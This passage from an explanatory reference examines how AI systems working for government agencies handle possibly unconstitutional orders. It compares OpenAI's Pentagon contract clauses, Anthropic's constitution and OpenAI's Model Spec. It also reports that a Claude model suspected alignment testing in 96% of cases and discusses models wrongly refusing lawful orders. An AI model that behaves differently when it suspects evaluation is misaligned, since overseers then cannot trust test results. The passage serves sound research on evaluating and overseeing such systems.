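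OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording in its own contract with the Pentagon, along with further terms. One bars the military from having the system direct autonomous weapons on its own where law or department policy requires human control. The lawyer thinks this achieves almost nothing, because little law requires human control and the department can change its policy. A clause that OpenAI added later does more, because it rules out deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from companies.

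The added clause would cover Order B. An agent with the clause in its instructions wouldn't need to predict how the Supreme Court will rule on purchased data, because the contract settles the question for most residents. But the lawyer reads the phrase as leaving out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily, so a version of Order B limited to those groups would be arguable again. He would prefer procedural terms, such as a right for the company to review each new kind of use and withdraw its product.

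### How developers word the threshold

Besides contracts that bind customers, developers publish rules for the models themselves. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic wrote that these bans are for "flagrant cases", in which Claude would clearly and knowingly be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely that it would be. In less certain cases, Claude should weigh everything relevant.

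This is close to the rule this reference examines, but "quite likely" is a lower bar than "clearly", perhaps much lower, depending on how the model understands the phrase. The ban also covers seizures of power, not unconstitutional orders in general. Order A, closing one newspaper, might not amount to a seizure of extreme control. If it doesn't, Claude would have to rely on its broader judgment, which under the constitution involves considering whether power is being used through fair processes or by getting round legal and constitutional limits. Anthropic has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, so it may not describe the version the Pentagon used.

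The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, barred models from taking illegal actions but didn't specify how sure a model must be that an action is illegal. That leaves each model to set its own threshold, even though a flat ban sounds stricter than Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means working out what people want when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight.

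That helps if an official has worded a lawful order badly, but less if the official's intent is the problem, as it was with the grants, where ChatGPT served Fox's purpose quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in practice, with its highest-ranking rules still warning against violating applicable laws. His main complaint is that several rules already settle many of the new examples, so those examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Difficult cases are the ones that matter for a threshold of clarity, because a model needs examples on both sides of the line to learn where it is.

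| Rule | What triggers it | What happens to an arguable order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, absolute bans | The model would clearly and knowingly do something on the list, or thinks this quite likely | The model weighs it case by case |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The action would break the law | The model has to decide how sure to be |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, general clause | The use is unlawful | The military can probably go ahead |
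| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, added clause | Deliberate surveillance of US persons or nationals | The clause forbids it if it fits the description |

Published rules also don't show how models actually behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec.

### Selected cases and suspicious models

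The grant case became public because people sued and kept asking for documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more, along with the evidence about ChatGPT, only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. If the grant holders had given up earlier, nobody outside would have known about the prompt. The GenAI.mil exchange became public because a user found the answer striking enough to post. A dull or evasive answer would have been less likely to make the news.

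We can't estimate how often AI systems help with unconstitutional orders or wrongly refuse lawful ones from cases that come to light in these ways, because nobody has published how many orders the systems handled. We also have nothing to compare the cases with, so we don't know whether ChatGPT would have objected if Fox had explained what the labels were for, or whether two junior clerks with the same instructions would have done better.

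A researcher could find out some of this by giving current models the same grant descriptions, stating the purpose, and asking them to send the notices. But a model may realise it is in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A tester can't assume that a model that suspects a test will behave as it otherwise would.

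This weakens the conclusion that a perfect score on 300 test orders puts the error rate below about 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 12 orders remain, and a perfect score on 12 is consistent with an error rate as high as 22%. An invented order to close a newspaper is likely to make the model suspect a test, because real officials seldom give such an order so bluntly, whereas a request to label a spreadsheet looks like ordinary work.

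Agencies could get better evidence by recording every order their agents receive, the agent's verdict on each and what happened next, and letting outside lawyers review a random sample. The sample would have to include orders that the agent carried out without comment, such as Fox's prompt.
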